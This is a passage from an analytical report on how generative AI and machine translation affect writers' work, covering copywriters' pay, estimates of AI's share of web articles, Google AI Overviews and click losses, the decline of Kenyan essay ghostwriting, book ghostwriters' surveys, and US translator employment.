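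This is one anonymous account, and Miller had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Germain gives no figures for the company's traffic or sales, so it's unclear whether the change helped the business or whether the company would have cut the team anyway.

### Half the pay for prompting and rewriting

The journalist Brian Merchant published a collection of copywriters' testimonies in December 2025. In one of them, a writer's pay fell by half when the job became prompting a model and rewriting its output.

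The effect of such a cut on a writer's hourly pay depends on how long the rewriting takes. If an article used to take five hours and pay $200, the writer earned $40 an hour. If it now pays $100 and takes three hours, based on the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the writer earns $33 an hour. If rewriting takes as long as writing did, the writer earns $20 an hour. Either way, the writer needs twice as many orders to earn the same total, while postings for content writing are falling.

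Merchant had asked for stories of lost work, so his collection can't show how common such cuts are, and writers who were doing well with AI had little reason to reply. Germain talked to one such writer, Rebecca Dugas, a copywriter with nine years of experience. Dugas uses AI for brainstorming, market research and reworking paragraphs, and says she delivers the same quality in a fraction of the time. Clients who want a text without AI pay her more. She expects there will always be well-paid work for talented, established writers. She may be right about her own clients, but the marketplace studies found no sign that experience protected writers in general.

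### AI writes half of new articles

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, provides the best-known figures on how much web writing is AI-generated. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite ran the articles through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks), counted an article as primarily AI-generated if a detector attributed most of it to AI, and averaged the three results. GPTZero gives only one label per article, so Graphite counted articles it labelled "mixed" as AI-generated.

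A year after ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were primarily AI-generated, and a year later the share was 48%. It has stayed near 50% since the first quarter of 2025 and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

Graphite also measured how often the detectors are wrong. They flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT existed, which people had almost certainly written. Graphite then had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.1% and 2% of these on average. Copyleaks did worst, missing 4.9% of the articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If t is the true share of AI articles, the share that a detector flags is

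flagged = t × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − t) × false alarm rate

With the average miss rate of 1.1% and false alarm rate of 1.7%, a flagged share of 49.9% implies a true share (t) of 49.6%, so errors of this size barely change the estimate.

However, Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had edited. Miller spent months making such drafts sound human, and after his dismissal he joined Undetectable AI, whose software makes AI text harder to identify. If detectors missed 30% of the AI articles online, the true share would be 71%. The plateau is therefore less certain than the rise before it. Graphite suspects that companies stopped expanding their use of AI because AI articles did badly in search, but more companies may now be editing their drafts, or newer models may be harder to detect.

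When old and new pages are counted together, the share containing AI text has kept rising. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

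The two studies don't contradict each other, because AI's share of all pages will keep rising as long as it is below AI's share of new pages. But if the share of new pages is constant, it is harder to explain why the rise would speed up. Visokay and colleagues include every language and every kind of page with enough text, so AI may now be spreading mostly through pages that aren't articles.

About four-fifths of the increase came from the sites with the weakest links to the rest of the web, though these also hold 70% of the pages. Most belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Businesses like these could have ordered the "about us" pages for which marketplace postings fell so steeply, but many had probably never paid a writer.

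Two other studies give lower figures than Graphite's. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used one detector on English-language pages and did not correct for the detector's errors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites of mostly machine-written prose and found that they sell goods and services more often than other sites. Their operators seem to rely on one-off visits and make less effort to win subscribers. The paper describes its figure as a lower bound because the free detector it used misses text from the newest models.

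| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles, primarily AI-generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Pew Research Center | All English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, including AI-edited ones | August 2026 | 24% |
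| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly machine-written English prose | January to July 2026 | 21% |

These figures are shares of articles, not of jobs. If people wrote 1,000 articles a month before ChatGPT, and companies now publish 500 by humans and 500 by AI, writers have lost half their work. If companies now publish 1,000 of each, the AI share is still 50%, but writers have lost no work. Graphite reports only shares, not totals, so its data can't distinguish these cases. Many AI articles probably exist only because they cost almost nothing, and their publishers would never have hired anyone to write them.

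### Most articles that rank are human-written

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* looked at which articles people find. In June 2025, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases and ran the articles through a single detector, Surfer. Surfer classified 86% of them as written by people and 14% as AI-generated. The AI share was 7% among articles ranked first and 18% among articles that the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity cited.

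Detector errors matter more here because the AI share is small. Surfer wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of AI articles, so by the formula above the true share is about 10% overall and 3% among articles ranked first.

Graphite has a commercial interest in this result. It earns its money by helping companies such as Adobe and Webflow get more visitors, and companies would have less need for it if AI articles ranked as well as others. Graphite also suggests that AI drafts with heavy human editing may do better, which it didn't test. But He and Govindan, who are academics, got a similar result from another search engine. They searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results consisted mostly of AI text.

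Graphite's findings don't show that Google ranks articles lower because AI wrote them. Graphite chose articles by search phrase, not by date, so many of them may be older than ChatGPT. Well-known sites also rank higher because other sites link to them, and they may publish fewer AI articles. Graphite tried to make the comparison fairer by pairing human and AI articles that ranked for the same phrase. The human articles ranked higher on average, but the pairing doesn't account for differences between the sites.

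AI articles can still be worth buying despite their low rankings. If a human article costs $150 and an AI article $2, the AI article needs only one seventy-fifth as many visits to earn back its cost. A company can publish a hundred AI articles and hope a few rank well.

### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

Google prohibits scaled content abuse, which *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. An earlier rule covered automatically generated content, while the new one applies to content "no matter how it's created", including human work. Google accepts the use of generative AI to help research and structure original content, but warns against using it to generate many pages that add no value for users. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from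 the results.

So the rule doesn't protect writers from AI. It can apply to worthless pages written by hundreds of paid freelancers, and it allows a few useful pages written by AI. Some sites have lost a lot of visibility. The search consultancy GSQi describes one that stopped appearing for more than 14,000 search phrases after Google's August 2026 spam update. A detector rated the long texts at the bottom of its pages as almost certainly AI-generated, but they may not have been the reason. GSQi also classed the site as "thin affiliate", meaning it earned commissions on other companies' products and added little of its own.

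Google's announcements have also hurt people who write everything themselves. Germain reports that some clients now run everything they receive through a detector because they worry that Google might penalise AI text, and that writers say they have lost jobs over false accusations. If a detector has a false alarm rate of 1.8% and its errors are independent, a writer who delivers 50 articles a year has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.982^50).

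### Search engines that answer the question themselves

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. These are summaries, written by a model, that usually appear above the search results and link to a few sources. Even a well-written article at the top of the rankings can lose readers to them.

The best evidence is a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who used a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Over 95% of this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure.

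On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 outside links per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people whose extension had hidden it. The groups behaved almost identically on other searches, so the overviews must have caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen give slightly larger figures: 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches that end without any click. People who saw overviews didn't search more often to make up for clicking less, and they didn't find the results more useful.

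Overviews appeared on 42% of searches. The draft's figures imply a loss of about 15% of clicks across all searches, including those without an overview. The participants were active internet users on desktop computers, so the loss may differ on phones.

A year earlier, Pew Research Center had found a similar pattern without an experiment. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview. On pages with one, they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the overview in only 1%. Chapekis and colleagues repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so they may have misclassified some. Overviews were more common for long searches and for questions, which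 many search-optimised articles are written to answer.

The effect on Wikipedia was smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024, when Google didn't yet show overviews by default in Germany and France. After May 2024, search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss came from American readers, their visits fell by 12–14%.

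Some publishers report much larger losses. UCLA Anderson Review writes that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 and that the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews can't explain all of the drop in traffic, since Google introduced them two years into that period.

For writers, the two kinds of competition make each other worse. An article that costs $150 might bring 300 visits a month, each worth two cents in advertising. Over three years it would earn $216, a profit of $66. If an overview takes away 40% of the visits, the article earns $130 and the owner loses $20. An AI article that costs $2 would still make a profit with a tenth of the remaining visits, so the owner stops ordering from the human writer and can have a model write the article instead.

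Companies that sell something themselves are in a different position, because one visitor who orders a heat pump is worth more to the installer than thousands who look at an advertisement. The installer will probably still want the article and only has to decide who writes it. Advertising copy also seems less exposed to lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on sponsored links, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small change. The people who write those advertisements still face competition from models for the writing.

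## Ghostwriting: student essays and books

Ghostwriting is writing that someone pays for and then publishes or submits under their own name. Prices range from $50 for a student's essay to $100,000 for a chief executive's book manuscript. Both jobs involve researching, drafting and editing text that has to pass as the client's own. But the essay trade in Kenya has all but collapsed since ChatGPT's release, while most book ghostwriters said in 2025 that AI had not reduced demand for their work.

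### Essays to order from Nairobi

Many of the people who write essays for American and British students live in Kenya, where they call the job "academic writing". Universities call it contract cheating. Walker (2019) studied 27 current and former writers, all students or recent graduates, for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The White-Collar Hustle*. Most wrote while studying, while looking for other work, or to top up a salary. One job advertisement in the thesis offered 500 shillings a page, then about $5, to experienced writers who knew the usual citation styles.

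Students usually ordered through a website and paid $20 to $50 a page, according to CBS News' *As online education grows, the business of cheating is booming*. The BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* describes sites that showed invented Western writers and kept up to half the fee. Writers needed an account to take orders. The World (2020) reports that people bought these accounts for $800 and shared them, and that sites fired writers who contacted students directly. Many account owners passed the orders on to other Kenyans and kept about 75% of the money.

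If both cuts applied to a $30 page, the site would keep $15, the account owner $11.25 and the writer $3.75. Not every order went through two middlemen, but on those that did, the writer had almost no way to compete on price, because even working for free would have lowered the student's bill only from $30 to $26.25.

Some writers went on to start their own essay businesses and hire others. Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur wrote about one of them, Teresios Bundi, in the *New York Times* in September 2026, and The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* summarises their report. Bundi's first order was two pages on the health benefits of an unfamiliar fruit, which took him three hours and paid $7. He estimates that he wrote more than 2,500 essays in twelve years, or about four a week. After graduating in 2015, he started a business that charged $40 to $70 a paper, and filled a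 rented house with desks and mattresses for the students he hired. The business paid him at least five times as much as a job in public health, the subject of his degree.

Nobody knows how many people did this work. The *Times* cites researchers who estimate that 40,000 or more did it in Nairobi alone at the peak early this decade, and The Guardian's *Inside the world of Kenya's 'shadow scholars'* (2025) gives the same estimate. Walker cites an earlier estimate of 20,000 for the whole country. In March 2019 she found 2,671 Kenyans offering academic writing on Upwork and 2,790 on Freelancer.com, but these counts include some people twice and miss everyone who worked through another person's account. Incomes are also uncertain. Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* (2023) gives a range of $29 to $14,524 a month.

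### Why students could do without the writer

An essay assignment is almost a finished prompt, because the teacher has written down the question, the length and the citation style. A student who hires a writer just forwards these instructions. Bundi knew nothing about the student who ordered the fruit essay and didn't need to, because the facts were in published sources and nobody would use the text after the teacher had graded it. The student can now paste the same instructions into ChatGPT and get an essay in a minute, for free and without a writer in Nairobi knowing about the cheating.

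In January 2023 the online learning platform Study.com surveyed more than 1,000 American students, and 53% said they had used ChatGPT to write an essay. The true share may have been much lower, because ChatGPT had been out for two months at most and the respondents probably weren't typical students. In August 2026 a committee at MIT found that AI could complete almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate courses.

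Early on, the risk of getting caught gave students who used ChatGPT one good reason to go back to human writers. Harold, a student in Wisconsin, told Context that he had spent $1,100 on four essays by Kenyan writers. He then tried ChatGPT, had one assignment returned and went back to the writers. Langat, a Kenyan writer, said his income fell at the start of 2023 and recovered once lecturers began to recognise AI text.

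The recovery didn't last. A writer with more than six years in the trade later told People Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, that jobs had become very hard to get except from long-standing clients. By September 2026, according to the *Times* report, the trade had shrunk to almost nothing. This is the reporters' judgment, as they have no count of the trade's size either then or at its peak.

The most detailed figures on lost income come from a writer called Collins, whom Rest of World interviewed in 2023. He made $900 to $1,200 a month in 2022 and $500 to $800 after ChatGPT spread, while his monthly assignments fell from between 50 and 70 to between 30 and 40-odd. At the midpoints of these ranges, his pay per assignment stayed at roughly $17.50, so his income fell because he had fewer assignments. Another writer, Wade Brian, went from as many as 60 assignments a month to barely ten.

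These are two people's recollections, and AI may not explain all of their losses. A third writer told Rest of World that work was already getting harder to find because so many people had joined the trade in recent years. Universities also reacted to ChatGPT. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, began giving quizzes in class, for example. Students can't hand in a bought essay for work they do in a classroom, so writers in Nairobi can lose orders even from students who don't use ChatGPT to cheat. The marketplace studies could compare writers with other freelancers over the same months, but nobody has comparable data for an illegal or half-hidden trade.

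Some of the writers now use models themselves. Collins, who lost customers to AI, has ChatGPT produce the text he used to outsource to other freelancers. Account owners like him can use a model to write essays more easily than students can, because they know what a passable essay looks like and can fix a bad one. The freelancers they hired lost work twice, first when students stopped ordering and again when account owners used a model for the remaining orders.

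Most of the remaining jobs consist of rewriting AI papers so that universities' detection software doesn't flag them. One writer, who drafts with AI and rewrites by hand, told the *Times* that business was as good as ever. In 2023, John Kamau, a writer since 2014, told Rest of World that disguising AI text took a lot of time and effort and that there would still be work. There is apparently only enough for a small part of the earlier workforce.

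### How a book ghostwriter works

Publishers Weekly reports that a quarter of the 269 ghostwriters in a survey had charged at least $100,000 for their last nonfiction manuscript. Half had charged $10,000 to $20,000 for their last book proposal, the document that an author's agent sends to publishers.

*AI Is Changing Ghostwriting, and Other Top Takeaways* (Rafter, 2025) describes how ghostwriters who attended a New York conference work. Some talk to the author for hours before the first recorded interview, so that the author feels comfortable enough to open up. The ghostwriter then has to find the book's argument, because a founder with thirty years of anecdotes may not know which of them belong together or what they show. Some ghostwriters do all the research before writing, and others research and write one chapter at a time.

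Ghostwriters at the conference considered capturing the author's voice their most important job. To do this, they read what the author has written, listen to old interviews and replay their own recordings. They then write a draft and revise it. Revising gets harder when several people comment, such as a chief executive and their spouse. Throughout the work, ghostwriters hear things the author doesn't want published or shared with anyone else.

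Models now help with nearly all of these steps. For *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) asked writers which tasks they use AI for at least sometimes. In the survey, 68% of book ghostwriters use AI, and the percentages in the table refer only to them.

| Step | What models do | Share of AI-using book ghostwriters |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and researching | Replace web search | 77% |
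| Finding the argument | Brainstorm | 63% |
| | Generate outlines | 54% |
| Capturing the voice | Suggest words and phrases | 57% |
| Drafting | Generate text that the writer then edits | 54% |
| | Generate text for publication without much editing | 5% |
| Revising | Look for flaws and inconsistencies | 48% |
| | Argue against the text to find weak points | 49% |

The figures on drafting contradict what ghostwriters say in public. Rafter reports that those who used AI said, "to a person", that they didn't use it to write. But if 54% of the 68% who use AI have it generate text, about 37% of all book ghostwriters do so at least sometimes. Perhaps they don't count a rough draft as writing. They may also be more candid in a confidential survey than in front of literary agents and publishers.

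The table doesn't include interviewing, although models do some of the work around it. Some ghostwriters have AI research a prospective client before the first meeting, and most of those at the conference had software transcribe their recordings. One respondent to Bernoff's survey uploads more than ten hours of transcribed interviews to a model, which helps with the outline and with matching the client's tone. Other ghostwriters still transcribe by hand because it helps them pick up the author's voice.

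The effect of transcription software on a worker depends on what else the client is buying. Frida Mwangi, a Kenyan who also appears in the *Times* report, sold only transcripts. She transcribed interviews for a living from 2015 and lost the work as software took it over. The same kind of software saves hours on every book for an American ghostwriter, whose clients are paying for the writing.

AI makes it harder for ghostwriters to keep an author's material confidential. Anything a ghostwriter uploads to a public chatbot may end up in the training data of a later model unless the ghostwriter changes the settings. An author who has told the ghostwriter about a divorce or an unannounced merger has good reason to ask where the recordings go.

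### A survey by an agency that sells ghostwriting

The main evidence on ghostwriters' income is the survey Bernoff ran with Gotham Ghostwriters, a New York agency that matches authors with ghostwriters. It covers 1,190 writing professionals and, separately, 291 fiction authors. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports its main results, including that 61% of the writers use AI tools.

Bernoff asked the 806 respondents who were freelancers or worked in agencies of ten people or fewer about lost work. Of these, 45% said AI had reduced demand for their work, 49% saw no change and 6% reported more demand. Income had fallen for 40% and risen for 7%, by their own report. These figures don't measure how much each person lost, so a writer who lost one client out of twenty counts the same as one who lost them all.

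According to Gotham Ghostwriters' *Emerging Divide Between AI Users and Nonusers Creates Opportunity* (2025), ghostwriters were only half as likely as other writers to report reduced demand or reduced income. That would mean just under a quarter of ghostwriters reported less demand and about a fifth reported less income. The agency concludes that ghostwriting "may be AI-proof". The survey report itself doesn't break these answers down by profession, and only about 120 respondents, roughly a tenth of the total, were mainly book ghostwriters. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance even in such a small group, but it may be due to which ghostwriters and other writers answered the survey.

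Gotham would lose business if authors believed that a chatbot could write their book, so it has an interest in the "AI-proof" conclusion. Bernoff calls the agency his "financial sponsor" in *What's really happening with AI and writers*, an article for the publishers' association IBPA. Gotham's chief executive, Dan Gerstein, conceived the survey and advised on recruiting participants and framing the findings, according to Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Study*. The invitations went out through groups such as the Association of Ghostwriters and the American Society of Journalists and Authors, so ghostwriters who had run out of clients and taken jobs elsewhere were less likely to see one.

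The figures may still be right. Gotham also published the 45% and the 40%, which are bad news for the freelancers in its network. But the claim rests on one unpublished breakdown by an interested party, so it needs independent support.

The results of the second survey aren't out yet. Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff promise to publish them early in 2027, according to the form for participants, *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026). Comparing the two years should show whether ghostwriters' losses have grown, though people who left the trade in between will again be missing.

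### Do advanced AI users earn more because of AI?

Bernoff reports that advanced AI users have a median income of $120,100, 64% more than the $73,400 of nonusers. Advanced users use AI every day and for at least six kinds of task a week. Bernoff concludes that the most intense users are becoming more productive and in some cases earning more, and advises other writers to follow them, but the income gap is poor evidence for this advice.

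Writers who use AI more don't consistently earn more, as we would expect if using AI raised income. "Dabblers", who use it only now and then or for one or two tasks a week, have a median income of $101,200, slightly above the $100,000 of "basic" users, who use it for three to five tasks a week. The dabblers' median is also about $28,000 above that of nonusers, which is more than half of the $47,000 gap between nonusers and advanced users. It's hard to believe that such light use adds $28,000 a year to a writer's income.

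The groups also differ in their mix of professions. In Bernoff's data, 26% of content marketing writers are advanced users and 27% are nonusers, while among copy editors the shares are 2% and 67%. If, to use invented incomes, 100 copy editors earned $60,000 each and 100 content marketing writers earned $110,000 each, the advanced users would earn 43% more than the nonusers even if AI had no effect on anyone's pay. The advanced users would be 2 copy editors and 26 marketing writers, with an average income of $106,000. The nonusers would be 67 copy editors and 27 marketing writers, with an average of $74,000.

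Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a writer with several corporate clients has more work to speed up and can easily afford three subscriptions. Working hours explain little of the gap, as advanced users write and edit for 33 hours a week and nonusers for 31.

The answers about change are somewhat better evidence, because each writer compares the present with their own past. Among advanced users, 25% said AI had raised their income, compared with 1% of nonusers. AI probably did help some of these people, though someone who has put a lot of effort into learning a tool may be too quick to credit it with a good year. Even among advanced users, more people (31%) said AI had lowered their income.

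### Rules for disclosing AI use

In April 2026 a working group that Gotham had convened published a set of voluntary rules, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026). Its members included Bernoff, Gotham's president and the founder of the Association of Ghostwriters. They recommend that every writer for hire tell clients and publishers exactly how they use AI, and provide a checklist in three groups, ordered roughly by how likely clients are to object:

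- administrative uses, such as transcribing interviews and checking spelling
- research and collaboration, such as summarising papers and brainstorming
- generative uses, such as outlines, headings and first drafts

The working group considers a blanket contractual ban on AI unworkable, because spelling checkers and web search now contain it. Writer and client should instead agree on which items of the checklist they allow. The only item the group advises against altogether is generating text that nobody will revise. The US Copyright Office has ruled that material generated entirely by AI has no copyright protection, which matters because an author who pays $100,000 for a book presumably wants to own the rights to it.

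Clients also have a duty to disclose any AI-written source material they hand over, because it may contain invented facts, false quotations or passages copied from elsewhere. Without a warning, a ghostwriter might mistake an anecdote that a chatbot made up in the client's notes for a real memory. The working group holds writer and client jointly responsible for accuracy.

The rules create no obligations to the reader, who often doesn't know there is a ghostwriter. They are binding only if the parties write them into a contract. But they address common practice. In 2025, more than half of the book ghostwriters who use AI had it produce outlines and first drafts, which are among the uses that clients are most likely to object to. Bernoff (2026) hoped that other writers and editors could use the rules as a framework.

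### Does trust protect the work?

Gerstein argues that AI is bringing ghostwriters new customers. In Mediabistro's *Ghostwriters Just Got an AI Rulebook. Here's What's in It* (2026), he calls them "AI refugees", people who tried to write their book with ChatGPT and got an unsatisfactory or unusable result. He expects this to continue because a model can't find stories that exist only in the author's head, or win the author's trust and get them to open up.

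The first reason is a good one, because what the author knows and has never written down is missing from a model's training data, and somebody has to get it out of them. The second is harder to judge. An author can dictate the same stories into a phone and have a chatbot ask follow-up questions. Some people will tell a machine less than they would tell a sympathetic person, and others may tell it more because it won't repeat their stories to people they know. Gerstein offers no evidence either way.

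Gerstein's refugees don't show that demand is holding up, because an agency meets only the people whose attempts with ChatGPT failed. Suppose 100 people a year used to hire a ghostwriter. Now 60 of them try ChatGPT first, and 20 are happy with the result while 40 come to an agency with a bad draft. The agency sees 40 clients of a new kind, but its total number of clients has fallen from 100 to 80. ChatGPT may also lead some people to start a book when they would never have considered hiring anyone, and some of them may end up with a ghostwriter. The number of contracts Gotham signs each year would show whether its own business has grown or shrunk, but Gerstein gave Mediabistro no figures.

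Some evidence suggests that ghostwriters have lost commissions to AI. If Gotham's comparison is right, almost a quarter had already seen demand fall because of AI by 2025. One book ghostwriter in Bernoff's survey complained that potential clients regard AI as a replacement for human writers. Another wrote that AI can generate book proposals "without spending $10K for a writer to do it". Ghostwriters could plausibly lose proposals first, because these follow a familiar pattern of overview, chapter outline and sample chapter, and only a handful of agents and editors read them. Of the book ghostwriters, 71% expect opportunities for professional writers to decrease over the next five years, about the same as the 73% of all writing professionals who do.

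In the survey, 80% of speechwriters and executive communications writers expect fewer opportunities, the highest share of any profession. This is a challenge to the trust argument, because speechwriters often work closely with one executive or politician for years and need to know how that person talks. Trust should therefore protect them at least as well as it protects book ghostwriters. One of them wrote that clients and readers often don't care how accurate or good the writing is, as long as it's done. The 80% figure reflects expectations rather than lost jobs, but these writers know their clients well.

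AI use has spread fastest in short corporate texts. Aerts (2026) reports in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* that 48% of the releases on the distribution service PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI-generated text, about twice the share a year earlier. She also reports that people use AI more for LinkedIn posts than for almost any other kind of writing. Aerts wrote the article for Pangram, which sells AI detection. The figures don't show who used the AI, and it may have been the same communications staff who wrote the releases before. Executives who now use a chatbot to help write their LinkedIn posts may never have paid anyone to write them.

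An executive may trust the same ghostwriter with a LinkedIn post and a book, but the post is easier to produce with a chatbot instead. It needs one idea, which the executive can type in a sentence, and the result takes a minute to check. A book needs hundreds of details that the executive has to remember, and someone has to notice when a story in chapter nine contradicts one in chapter two. Even with a good model, an author who does this alone spends many hours on it. If the author's time is worth $500 an hour, 100 hours cost $50,000, half the fee of a $100,000 ghostwriter. A false quotation in the book can also cause the author trouble for years. Trust probably helps ghostwriters win this work, but the author's lack of time and the consequences of mistakes may protect it just as much.

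Personal relationships also seem to have helped in Kenya, where the writers who still found work were those with long-standing clients. Those clients could have used ChatGPT instead. Perhaps they stayed because they trusted their writer, whose essays had already got past the professor, but they would need the writer only until they graduated.

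## Translators' employment and pay since Google Translate

The effect of software on translators' work is easier to track than ChatGPT's effect on essay writers in Nairobi, because the US government counts translators every year and software competed with them long before ChatGPT. In an essay for the foundation Convoco, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey traces machine translation back to an experiment on an IBM computer in 1954. The website Babel Fish made it widely available in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. Google switched to neural networks, which translate much more fluently, in 2016, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. Most of the evidence on translators therefore concerns machine translation before generative models.

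### 28,000 jobs that never appeared

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after the release of the Google Translate app. They measured adoption by how often people in each area searched for Google Translate. Employment of translators and interpreters did worse in areas with more searches. Frey estimates that, as a result, the country gained about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have.

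The 28,000 lost jobs are mostly positions that were never created, not dismissals. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), the two economists' summary for a wider audience, describes a "decline" in translator employment in areas with high adoption, but nationally the occupation was still growing for most of the period. According to the trade publication Slator, the US had about 78,300 jobs for translators and interpreters in 2023. Another 28,000 would have brought the total to about 106,000, so the occupation was roughly a quarter smaller than it would have been. ChatGPT existed for only the last 13 months of the period and can't explain much of the gap, which apparently resulted mainly from Google Translate, a free app that made many mistakes.

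Simply comparing translators' employment between areas with more and less Google Translate use can mislead. A city with many immigrants probably has both more searches for Google Translate and more work for interpreters, which would hide any harm from the app. In other cities, people may use the app because translators are already scarce, which would make it look as if the app had caused the shortage.

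Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore checked their result with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the app but has no other effect on translators' jobs. In an invented example, some cities get fast mobile internet early for reasons unrelated to languages, and people there use the app 10% more. If those cities end up with 5% fewer translators than the others, each 1% increase in use reduces the number of translators by 0.5%. The method fails if the instrument also affects translators in another way. Fast internet could, for example, make it easier for local agencies to hire translators abroad.

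The check supported the original finding, and so did a series of placebo tests, which look for an effect in places or periods where there shouldn't be one.

Searches for Google Translate are a crude measure. Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation company wxrks, objects that the people who search for it aren't the people who pay translators. Ordinary users want to read a web page, he argues, while large companies buy translation through procurement departments. But a crude measure usually makes a real relationship look weaker, so this objection doesn't easily explain why one appeared. The national total of 28,000 is less certain than the direction of the effect, because a comparison of local markets can miss a loss or record it in the wrong place when, for example, a translator in Ohio loses a client in California.

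*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* compares languages instead of places, using Google's switch to neural networks as a natural experiment on a large freelancing platform. The number of translation jobs fell considerably for the languages the new system covered, and it fell more for standardised texts than for creative ones. This evidence also predates generative models, and it doesn't rely on data about what people searched for.

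### Fewer job ads that ask for a foreign language

Most people who use a second language at work aren't translators. They include salespeople with Mexican customers and people who answer the phone in hospitals. Llanos-Paredes and Frey analysed millions of job advertisements and found that demand for speakers of Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German fell in areas that used machine translation heavily, relative to other areas. The effect was weaker in IT and engineering. Frey suggests this is because people in advanced technical jobs still need languages for complicated conversations.

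When an employer drops Spanish from a job advertisement, bilingual people have one less advantage over other applicants. This finding doesn't mean they became unemployed, because the employer may still hire someone for the job. Some translators who leave the profession would presumably have looked for jobs like these.

### Growth slowed after 2010, and employment fell after 2019

The longest official series covers employees but not the self-employed. Its figures for 2002 and 2011 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary* reproduces the later figures.

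| Year | Employed translators and interpreters | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,600 | |
| 2011 | 47,950 | +11% |
| 2019 | 58,870 | +3% |
| 2021 | 52,170 | −6% |
| 2025 | 52,060 | 0% |

The slowdown around 2010 fits the arrival of the app, but some slowdown was likely anyway because an occupation can't grow by 11% a year forever. The comparison between local markets is therefore better evidence of the app's effect than the national trend.

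The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. The number of employees fell by 12% between May 2019 and May 2025. The share fell further because employment in other occupations increased.

Almost all of the recent fall had happened by May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, so the dates don't fit generative models very well, although the newspaper links the fall to newer AI products. By then the pandemic had closed many of the schools, courts and clinics where interpreters work. The bureau also introduced a new estimation method in 2021, and the published median wage dropped by 6% in the same release, so part of the fall may come from the change in method. The number of employees has hardly changed since then. Each estimate pools survey responses from three years, which would blur a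 recent drop but probably not hide a large one.

The decline in interpreting and translation jobs since 2023 appears to be entirely among the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, which includes them, lists 78,300 jobs in 2023, 32% of them held by self-employed workers, and 73,900 in 2025, 28% of them self-employed. By these figures, the number of self-employed workers fell by about a sixth, from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. The exact loss is uncertain because the shares are rounded and the bureau revises its estimates between editions.

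Not every count shows a fall. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, which relies on a household survey, estimates that the occupation had 81,854 people in 2018 and 82,682 in 2024. The margin of error is around 7,000, so a loss of several thousand could easily go undetected.

All these figures combine translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. If 6,000 of 24,000 translators left the occupation and 6,000 interpreters joined it, the official count would not change. Interpreters are a large part of the total. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, schools and general hospitals employ 29% of the group, and most of these people presumably interpret for pupils, parents and patients. So Garicano's remark that the number of translators hasn't dropped is about right for the combined group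 of employees since 2021, but the figures are weak evidence about people who translate documents.

### Pay is above the median and below the average

The Financial Times found that translators' typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their median pay at $60,170 in May 2025, well above the $50,980 median for all occupations.

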